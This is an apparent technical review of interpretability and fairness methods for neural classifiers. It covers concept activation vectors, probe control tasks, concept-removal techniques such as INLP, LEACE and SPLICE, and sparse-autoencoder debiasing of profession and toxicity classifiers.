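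### Entangled concepts

Sometimes a CAV includes a second concept because the two are correlated in the data. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it with artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. In one version, every combination of colour and shape was equally common. In another, all red shapes were triangles. In a third, all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red.

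The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first version and slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as separate CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts pointed in partly opposite directions, so the one for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues then tested a network's output for "striped triangle", a label that depends only on pattern and shape. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores. In the second, "red" did too. They argue that the score for "red" is misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, most likely without using colour.

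Their argument isn't conclusive. If every red shape is a triangle, a network can treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without misclassifying any of those images. Testing whether it does would require showing it a red striped square. The TCAV score can't answer the question either, since it would be high whether or not the network uses red.

The same problem arises with toxicity classifiers. In the Civil Comments data, comments about gay people are toxic more often than average, so a concept activation vector (CAV) for mentions of this group may also partly capture toxicity. A high score for the CAV could therefore mean that the mention itself makes the classifier rate a comment as more toxic, or only that the CAV partly captures toxicity.

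A language model's own errors can also entangle concepts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes a direction for logical validity by comparing arguments that the model classifies as valid with those it classifies as invalid. This method suits the study of what the model treats as valid. But if the model tends to accept arguments with believable conclusions, the direction will also contain plausibility, so it shouldn't be called "validity" without qualification.

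### Accurate at every layer, with opposite answers

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that two CAVs for the same concept agree. Nicolson and colleagues computed CAVs for shapes at several layers of a network trained on their artificial images, and all were more than 93% accurate. Yet for the label "solid red square", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In a network trained on photographs, CAVs for "striped" were more than 96% accurate, but only the one from a late layer suggested that stripes matter for recognising tigers and leopards.

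Nicolson and colleagues proved that steps along CAVs in two layers can have exactly the same effect for every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a part that repeats with each step along the first CAV. An ordinary network is very unlikely to have this form, so CAVs from different layers measure somewhat different things.

To see how often this changes the conclusion, they computed a consistency score, |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is higher than that of random CAVs. The consistency score is 1 if the influence has the same sign in every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for the photographs. But 23% of the scores for the artificial images and 14% for the photographs were 0.5 or lower, meaning that the sign in at least a quarter of the layers was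 the opposite of the sign in the rest.

Testing several layers is therefore a good way to discover that a result is fragile, at least for images, but it doesn't show which layer is right. In a network for diagnosing skin cancer, CAVs for the presence of a ruler in the photograph gave opposite results at two layers, although their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Even when the layers agree, the CAVs could be tracking another concept that always accompanies the intended one and is present at every layer.

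### What the concept is compared with

The examples without the concept can matter as much as those with it. Nicolson and colleagues first computed CAVs for medical concepts in the skin cancer network by comparing images that showed the concept with random images, and these CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they replaced the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

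The more accurate CAVs seemed less meaningful. The CAV for regular blood vessel structures was now more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other, even though the concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because both CAVs were trained with the same negative examples. The probes may have learned to detect blood vessels of any kind, which was enough to separate examples of either concept from images without visible vessels. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

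A text probe could separate "Muslims are terrible" from random tweets by the word "Muslims" alone, but not from "Muslims are ordinary", which contains the same word. Sentences like the second, which resemble examples of the concept but lack it, are called hard negatives.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) builds text probes by pairing sentences that express a concept with sentences close in meaning that don't. It keeps a pair only if several language models agree on the labels. For some concepts it uses opposites instead, but points out that an opposite still expresses the concept. For example, "Muslims are wonderful" is a good contrast for finding the direction from praise to hostility, but not for detecting whether a sentence expresses any sentiment at all.

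Careful pairing doesn't help if the labels are wrong. In the collection this paper used, about 72% of the pairs for one concept, smuggling data out of a system, originally had their labels reversed. A probe that pointed in exactly the wrong direction would have matched about 72% of the original labels for that concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend hard negatives but didn't test them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) provides some evidence that they work for text. Checkervarty trained probes to detect harmful chatbot replies. Three of the four test collections paired harmful and harmless replies to the same prompt, so a probe that recognised only the topic would have done no better than chance. Probes trained on examples from the same collections reached an average AUC of at least 0.98. Probes can evidently learn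 more than the topic when the examples require it, though they may still use other cues that distinguish the replies.

### What control tasks control for

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, address a different worry, namely that a probe is so flexible that it learns the task by itself. As *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) explains, they give each word a random label and test whether a probe can learn these labels. Since the labels have no meaning, a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

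selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 7 points, so its high accuracy is only weak evidence about the representation. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 60% has a selectivity of 35 points and is more informative.

Some studies use a weaker version of Hewitt and Liang's random-label test that almost any probe would pass. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the correct ones. Accuracy dropped to about 50%, which they took as evidence that their probes don't learn the concepts on their own. But any probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on correct ones, however good it is at memorising. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by giving each word the same random label in training and testing.

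Even a proper control task can't rule out correlated cues. In the gender example, the representation encodes profession, and a probe that uses this information may be unable to memorise random labels. The probe would then have high selectivity even though it was partly detecting profession.

*Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires a second control, the best classifier one can build from superficial differences between the two sets of texts. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in the text reached 54.6%, which reduces the probe's lead from 53 points to 9.

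Much of the accuracy of Abdelwahab and colleagues' probes for ambition also comes from individual words. A probe using the average of a text's word vectors, before the network had processed them in context, reached 87% accuracy. In their comparison of probe sizes, the best probe for the same language model used the last token's vector and reached 92%. The probes aren't wrong to use words, which are legitimate evidence of ambition, as they are of hostility. But a detector that does hardly better than a word list shouldn't count as evidence that the network has a more abstract concept.

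Some probes do detect more than wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for what a request requires of a language model. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used only the text. The probes for harmful requests clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of this advantage on an independent set of prompts.

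### How far generated examples help

Language models can now write large numbers of matched examples, which makes hard negatives easy to produce, but the examples may cover only part of a concept. Checkervarty measured this for three concepts that one might monitor in chatbot conversations, namely whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of example. For instruction-following, the negative examples of one kind were replies that refused without good reason, and those of another were replies that contradicted a text the user had supplied.

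Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of example and tested them on the others. An AUC of 0.5 means chance.

| Concept | AUC on other kinds, generated examples | AUC on other kinds, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe for instruction-following trained on one kind of real example was barely better than chance on the others. Training on a mixture of all kinds took about five times as many generated examples to reach half of the possible improvement as training on the kind being tested. For a probe for high-stakes situations, the choice between the two made almost no difference. Adding more examples of the same kind is therefore a poor way to improve a detector when the concept includes several kinds that don't resemble each other.

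The generated examples also made all three concepts look more uniform than real examples did. A probe can do well on new examples from the same language model just because that model expresses the concept in a limited number of ways. Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that their accuracies may be misleading for this reason, since one model wrote both their training and test examples. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses 14 models but notes that they might all express a contrast in similar ways.

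The template sentences in the 2022 toxicity study are all of one kind, so a probe could classify new ones perfectly and still miss most other expressions of negative sentiment. Researchers could check this by testing the probe on a few hundred real comments, labelled by people, that express negative sentiment in other ways, along with friendly comments about each group that the probe might mistake for negative ones.

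## Does removing a concept from the representation make a classifier fair?

A misdirected probe does more harm when researchers use it to change a classifier than when they only use it to describe one. Concept removal changes a representation so that nobody can read a certain concept from it. Researchers hope that a classifier without information about whether an applicant is a woman, or whether a comment is about Muslims, can't treat the groups differently. They also use removal to test whether a classifier was using a concept. If it performs worse without the concept, it presumably was.

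Both uses depend on removing the whole concept and nothing else.

### From one gender direction to hundreds

The first attempts to remove a concept were on word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and others took the direction from "she" to "he" and set the component along it to zero for every word that isn't inherently gendered. In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and others trained new vectors that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could drop.

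Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender was still easy to recover from both kinds of "debiased" vectors. They used a clustering program to sort the debiased vectors of the 1,000 words that originally had the strongest gender associations into two groups, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words with the 2016 method and 85.6% with the 2018 method. A classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words also predicted the associations of 4,000 others, with accuracies of 88.9% and 96.5% respectively. Debiasing had moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The direction from "she" to "he" is a good measure of a word's gender association, but the vectors also encode that association in other ways.

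Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let probes find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Subtract from every representation x its component along the probe's direction w, which leaves x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w. The probe now gives every text the same score.
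3. Train a new probe on the results, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

On word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because INLP removes only what linear probes can find.

"Null It Out" also tested fairness on 393,423 online biographies, using a classifier that predicted which of 28 professions each person had. For each profession, it compared the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier recognised, then combined the differences into one number, the TPR gap. With BERT representations, 300 rounds of INLP lowered the gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

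Removing a concept lowers accuracy more when the concept is correlated with the label. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets and varied the share of positive tweets written in African-American English. At 50%, INLP hardly changed the accuracy (76% to 75%) and lowered the gap from 0.19 to 0.16. At 80%, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

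### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training removes a concept while the network is still learning. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the concept from the representation by minimising its own loss, L_adv. At the same time, the layers that produce the representation are trained to minimise L_main − λL_adv, where L_main is the loss on the actual task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches those layers. Ideally, the final representation is still useful for the task, but the adversary can't predict the concept from it.

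An adversary can fail to detect a concept that is still in the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg in which new classifiers of the same design as the adversary could often still extract the concept. Adversarial training also changes the network, so researchers can't use it to find out what an existing classifier uses.

### Amnesic probing

INLP leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it is better suited to that purpose. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it to study how BERT predicts words. They removed a grammatical property from the representation, passed the edited representation to the word-prediction layer, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because any damage to a representation can lower accuracy, they compared this fall with the fall from removing the same number of random directions.

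| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. A probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Removing part-of-speech information made them much worse. Across six properties, how accurately a probe could detect a property was unrelated to how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions.

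The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct value of the removed property and retrained the later layers. This fully restored accuracy for parts of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information as well.

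### How removal makes a fair classifier unfair

Kumar and colleagues argue that amnesic probing can indicate that a classifier uses a concept when it doesn't, and that removing a concept can introduce the bias it was meant to prevent. The previous section's hiring example shows how. Each person has a representation (p, g), for profession and gender, and the classifier's logit is p. The widest-margin probe for gender points along (1, 1), so INLP removes that direction.

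For example, a woman at (1, 2) and a man at (1, −3) both have a logit of 1. The woman's component along (1, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The man's is (−1, −1), and subtracting it leaves (2, −2). Their logits are now −0.5 and 2, so the classifier rejects the woman and accepts the man.

In general, the projection replaces p with (p − g)/2. A classifier that ignored gender now gives it as much weight as profession. Retraining the classifier wouldn't help, because p − g is the only information left. A second round of INLP would remove that too and map everyone to (0, 0).

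Kumar and colleagues proved that both problems are general. If the probe gives any weight to the main-task features, the first projection damages those features or mixes them with the concept, and later projections can't undo this. Each later projection also shortens the representations unless earlier rounds have removed the new probe's direction, so enough rounds can destroy the representations entirely.

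They proved a similar result for adversarial training. For example, suppose a network must compress each person's profession feature p and gender feature g into one number. The women are at (p, g) = (1, 1) and (−3, 1), and the men are at (3, −1) and (−1, −1). If the network uses p alone, it separates the professions with a margin of 1, but an adversary can correctly predict three of the four genders by calling everyone below 2 a woman. If it uses (p + g)/√2, one woman and one man get 1.41, and the other two get −1.41. Both parts of the training objective therefore improve when the network uses gender, because the margin for profession is wider and the adversary can do no better than chance.

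The experiments of Kumar and colleagues covered four tasks:

- MultiNLI: whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never".
- Twitter-PAN16: whether a tweet mentions another user. The concept was the author's gender.
- Twitter-AAE: whether a tweet's sentiment is positive. The concept was the author's race.
- Synthetic text: whether a text contains a number word. The concept was the text's length.

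They began with "clean" classifiers, trained only on texts with the same value of the concept. Such a classifier could not learn a link between the concept and the label, so removing the concept should not change its accuracy. They then kept the classifier fixed and applied INLP using data in which the concept and the label were correlated to varying degrees.

Accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI at every level of correlation above zero, and it fell below 60% on the two Twitter tasks. On the synthetic texts, it eventually fell to chance even without a correlation. INLP's stopping rule makes this loss of accuracy likely. If the concept and the label agree in 80% of texts, a probe that can predict the label can predict the concept with 80% accuracy, so INLP can't stop until it has removed the label too.

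Stopping the removal early can be worse than not removing the concept at all. On the synthetic texts with 80% agreement, Kumar and colleagues found that when the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a text's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

An auditor using amnesic probing would see the drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the clean sentiment classifier relied on race. Comparing INLP with the removal of random directions wouldn't prevent this mistake, because random directions mostly miss the sentiment features, while the probes' directions tend to include them. Giving the network the author's race and retraining might reveal the error, since race can't fully replace the lost information about sentiment.

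Adversarial training did no better. Kumar and colleagues measured reliance on the concept by comparing a classifier's accuracy with a clean classifier's on texts that break the usual link between concept and label. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced the reliance but left much of it in place, and on the Twitter tasks it made no significant difference. It also caused a clean MultiNLI classifier to start using negation.

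### Removing as little as possible

Later methods try to avoid removing other information along with the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces the series of probes with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages. On word vectors, this made gender about as hard for linear probes to recover as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed other relationships between words less. In the hiring example, the group averages differ by (0, 4), so the projection removes only g, and both candidates keep their logit of 1.

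In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can predict a text's group no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average representation. Equal averages are enough because, for any convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every text's representation were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are the same, this replacement gives every text the same representation, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

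Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance. It first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated ("whitening"), then removes the direction in which the group averages differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the result is

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

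where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix.

The method used to remove a concept can change what amnesic probing finds. To remove parts of speech from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some of the information, while LEACE deleted 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8. Belrose and colleagues conclude that BERT's use of parts of speech is concentrated in layer 11, much later than the layers where probes detect them best.

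On the biographies, LEACE lowered the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the profession classifier on the modified representations brought the gap back up to 0.158, even though no linear probe could detect gender in the data as a whole.

One possible concern about any linear method is that it leaves nonlinear traces of the concept. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows the gradients of a neural network probe instead of a linear one, which also avoids INLP's loss of dimensions. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), concepts became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that general methods often lose a lot of other information, as expected if erasure is perfect. Nonlinear traces don't explain the bias of the retrained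 profession classifier, however, because that classifier was linear.

### Equal averages can require unequal treatment

LEACE makes the averages equal over all biographies, but that doesn't make them equal within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the concept and the label are correlated, a representation can't have both kinds of equality unless it loses all linear information about the label.

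A modified version of the hiring example shows why. Three quarters of the women are now at (1, 1) and the rest at (−1, 3), while three quarters of the men are at (−1, −1) and the rest at (1, −3). LEACE then changes the logit from p to (3p − g)/4.

| Person | Logit before | After LEACE | After removal within each profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Man (1, −3) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
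| Woman (−1, 3) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Man (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

After LEACE, every woman scores 1 lower than a man with the same profession. The average scores were originally 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, because more of the women had the profession the classifier detects. Making these averages equal while still distinguishing the professions requires penalising women.

He and colleagues give the general formula. Suppose a linear score is on average d higher for positive examples than for negative ones in both groups, and the share of positive examples is β higher in one group. That group's scores must then be on average βd lower than the other's for examples with the same label. Here, β is 0.5 and d is 2.

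The same would happen in toxicity detection. In the Civil Comments data, the share of toxic comments is about 20 percentage points higher among comments about gay people than overall. Suppose toxic comments score 5 logits higher than harmless ones. If someone used LEACE to erase mentions of gay people from the representation just before the classifier's final weighted sum, comments about them would score about 0.2 × 5 = 1 logit lower than equally toxic comments about others. An abusive comment about gay people with a predicted toxicity probability of 0.60 would drop to 0.36 and probably stay online.

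He and colleagues propose removing the concept separately within each label. The last column of the table shows the result. Gender is still partly predictable because profession predicts it, but the representation adds no further linear information about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement in their fairness experiments, training each probe on examples with a single label. Removing a concept this way relies on the labels being fair. If raters were too quick to call comments about a group toxic, the method would preserve their bias.

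The evidence so far comes from images. In one hospital's chest X-rays, 88% of those with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, and a linear classifier became less accurate at diagnosing collapsed lungs. Removing the tube concept separately within each diagnosis restored most of that accuracy and revealed little more about the tube than LEACE did.

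Another approach is to explicitly protect information about the label. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE. Like LEACE, it equalises the group averages, but it also keeps the covariance between the representation and the label unchanged. They tested it by removing gender from representations of biographies, and language from representations of toxic comments in three languages. As the correlation between concept and label grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-off group.

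They also proved that this advantage disappears if one retrains the final linear layer without a penalty on its weights, because both methods remove the same direction and the new layer can compensate for any other difference. SPLICE is therefore most useful when the final layer stays fixed, as in a large language model. In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before removal, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. For factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress", the multiplier was 15.71 before removal, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the factual link.

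Protecting one direction while removing a similar one can distort the rest of the representation. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, a linear map that deletes one and leaves the other intact must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 2.3 for a similarity of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. SPLICE is also subject to the conflict that He and colleagues describe. In the hiring example, it produces the logit p − g/3, which is LEACE's result multiplied by 4/3, so the penalty for women grows from 1 to 1.33.

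### Fairer predictions without removal

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, try to make two networks' representations independent. One network learns the task. The other has already learned to predict the sensitive attribute, such as gender, and stays fixed. Both receive the same text from BERT, and their hidden vectors are Z_y and Z_a. The task network minimises

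classification loss + β × W₁(p(Z_y, Z_a), p(Z_y)p(Z_a)),

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Here it compares real pairs of vectors with randomly matched ones, and it is zero if the vectors are independent. A third network estimates the distance by learning to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

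The method needs few labels for the sensitive attribute. Leteno and colleagues trained the gender network on 1% of the biographies, and got almost the same results when they trained it on 8,640 artificial sentences from another dataset instead.

The table compares the method with others on the biographies and on tweets in standard or African-American English. Fairness is 100 × (1 − TPR gap), and leakage is how accurately a new classifier can predict the group from the task network's representation.

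| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Leteno and colleagues | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.5 |
| Con (demographic parity version) | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Equal opportunity penalty | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |

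The method greatly improved fairness on the tweets without losing accuracy, yet the dialect was almost as easy to detect as before. The predictions therefore didn't become fairer because dialect was removed from the representation. Con, a 2022 method by Aili Shen and others, removed much more information about gender from the biographies, but its predictions were slightly less fair than those made with no fairness method.

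Increasing the penalty can reduce leakage without making the classifier fairer. When Leteno and colleagues raised the penalty, β, from 1 to 100 on the biographies, leakage fell from 96.7% to 77.7%, but fairness also fell, from 89.0 to 87.9, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%.

### Constraining the predictions instead

Kumar and colleagues suggest working directly on the predictions if the aim is fair decisions. Equal error rates for two groups are much easier to define than a representation that contains no gender. The last row of the table shows such a method, also by Shen and others, which adds a measure of unequal opportunity to the training loss. It did nearly as well as the method of Leteno and colleagues, although the comparison isn't exact because it also fine-tuned BERT.

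Another option is to train on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and require the classifier to treat both alike, as logit pairing does with identity terms. Kumar and colleagues point out that good pairs don't remove information the task needs. However, the pairs have to cover all the ways people express the concept, and someone has to write them or find rules for generating them.

Constraining error rates does not guarantee procedural fairness either. A toxicity classifier could give hostility half the usual weight in comments about disabled people and compensate by adding a fixed amount to the logit of every comment that mentions them. It might then catch the same share of toxic comments about disabled people as about everyone else, which is all that equality of opportunity requires, but flag a larger share of the harmless comments about them.

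## Do features found without human labels match human concepts better?

Probes, CAVs and concept removal all start with a concept that a researcher has chosen and defined by examples, so flawed examples lead to a flawed direction. Researchers can instead find recurring patterns in a network's representations without using labels, then look at each pattern and name it. This avoids the errors that come from a probe dataset, and it can uncover a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

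Clustering is one way to find such patterns. LACOAT, a method that Xuemin Yu and others published in 2024, collects a network's vectors for words in the context of its training texts and groups similar vectors. "Sick" can fall into one cluster in comments about illness and into another in insults. To explain a prediction, the method finds the words that influenced it most and the clusters they belong to, and a language model describes what those clusters have in common. But each occurrence of a word gets only one cluster, while the vector for "disgusting" in an attack on Muslims may reflect disgust, hostility and religion at once.

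### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe one vector with several patterns. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the representations of another network as sums:

x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_M v_M,

where x̂ is an approximation of the representation x, b is a constant vector and each v is a learned direction. The activations z are never negative. Each direction with its activation is called a unit here. Training minimises

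‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M),

so it penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and large total activation. The result is a long list of units, nearly all of them at zero for any given text.

For example, suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and b is zero. It can rewrite the representation (2.2, 1.6) exactly as 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with a total activation of 3.8. It can also use 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total of 3. The second version has the lower penalty, so training favours it.

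Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs with 64 times as many units as there are numbers in the representation. The SAEs' reconstructions still missed 1% to 15% of the variance, and how the classifier uses that part remains unexplained.

### A name is a claim

An SAE's units come without names. Researchers, or more often a language model, name each unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what those texts have in common. Naming a unit this way implies that it matches a human concept, responding to that concept and to nothing else. Finding the unit without human labels does not ensure that it does.

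In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE with 12,288 units on sentence vectors and had GPT-4o-mini label units from the ten or so sentences that activated them most strongly. One unit responds to Ajax the football club, HMS Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero, so it tracks a word rather than a concept. If its top sentences had all been about football, the label "Dutch football club" would have seemed accurate even though it missed the other uses.

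One can test a unit's name by asking a language model which new texts contain the named concept and comparing its answers with the unit's activations. The test should include texts that activate the unit weakly or not at all, because the strongest examples provide little evidence of where the unit stops responding.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues provide the clearest case of SAEs making a classifier fairer. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their online biographies, using representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. Projecting gender out of the representation wouldn't have helped, because the gender and profession labels matched exactly.

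Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if each unit were zero, and keep the units with the largest effects. This gave 67 units.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these units most and the words it makes more or less likely, then judge whether the unit is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero. There were 55, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
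4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those units still at zero.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the last two columns can be calculated from the first two. "Gender" in the table is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
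|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| 55 SAE units chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

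The original classifier got three quarters of the female professors and male nurses wrong. SHIFT with retraining raised accuracy for the lowest-scoring of the four groups from 24.4% to 89.0%. It did as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, though a four-point gap remained between people who fit the stereotype and people who don't.

Concept bottleneck probing, which lets the classifier see only how similar a text is to a list of named concepts, did less well. The two rows "chosen with labels" come from using the balanced data to find whatever contributed most to the gender signal. Human judgement matched this for SAE units, so the people reading the units evidently recognised the ones that mattered. (The published worst-group accuracy for units chosen with labels, 62.9%, can't be right if the groups are equal. Two groups that average 84.2% can't include one below 68.4%.)

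Marks and colleagues judged the units themselves, and they knew that gender was the shortcut because they had built it into the data. Someone who didn't know this might have kept some of the 55 units. The judgement was also fairly coarse, because they only had to decide whether a unit was unrelated to nursing, which is easier than establishing that it represents only gender.

### The same test on larger models

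*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its Pythia results for SHIFT and the original classifier are identical to the published ones, so only the Gemma results count as new evidence. The table gives accuracy in predicting profession.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
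|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 95.7% |

Yin and colleagues found that switching units off helped only a little until they also retrained the classifier, probably because the original classifier had put most of its weight on gender and had few useful weights left without it. The choice of units still matters, because retraining on biased biographies with the gender units still on would reproduce the original classifier. They also replaced the search for influential units with a sparse regression, which took 107 seconds on the larger model, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and gave similar accuracy after retraining.

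*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025) turn the biography task into a benchmark for SAEs. They replace the human reader with a probe trained on gender labels, which ranks the units. The score is 0 if switching off the top units doesn't help and 1 if it helps as much as training on balanced data. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), switching off 20 units of an enlarged but otherwise ordinary SAE scored between 0.006 and 0.047 on four pairs of professions. Combining several SAEs trained in sequence did better. Marks and colleagues switched off nearly three times as many units, spread over several parts of the network, so the low scores don't contradict their result, but they do show that gender is not confined to a handful of units in one place.

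*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) switched off units that link gender and profession in a language model, then tested the model on 720 sentences with a pronoun that looks ambiguous. Choosing units by their effect on the output gave the largest improvement on the 240 sentences where the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for the profession.

### Units for toxicity

Studies of toxicity have mostly used SAEs to detect or reduce it. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) fed a string of profane and derogatory words to two language models, collected the units that responded most strongly or most often, and discarded those whose automatic descriptions looked irrelevant. This left three to eight units per layer for reducing toxic output. *Less is Enough* (2026) had a language model guess each unit's concept from example texts, then used that guess to judge whether the unit could indicate toxic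 intentions.

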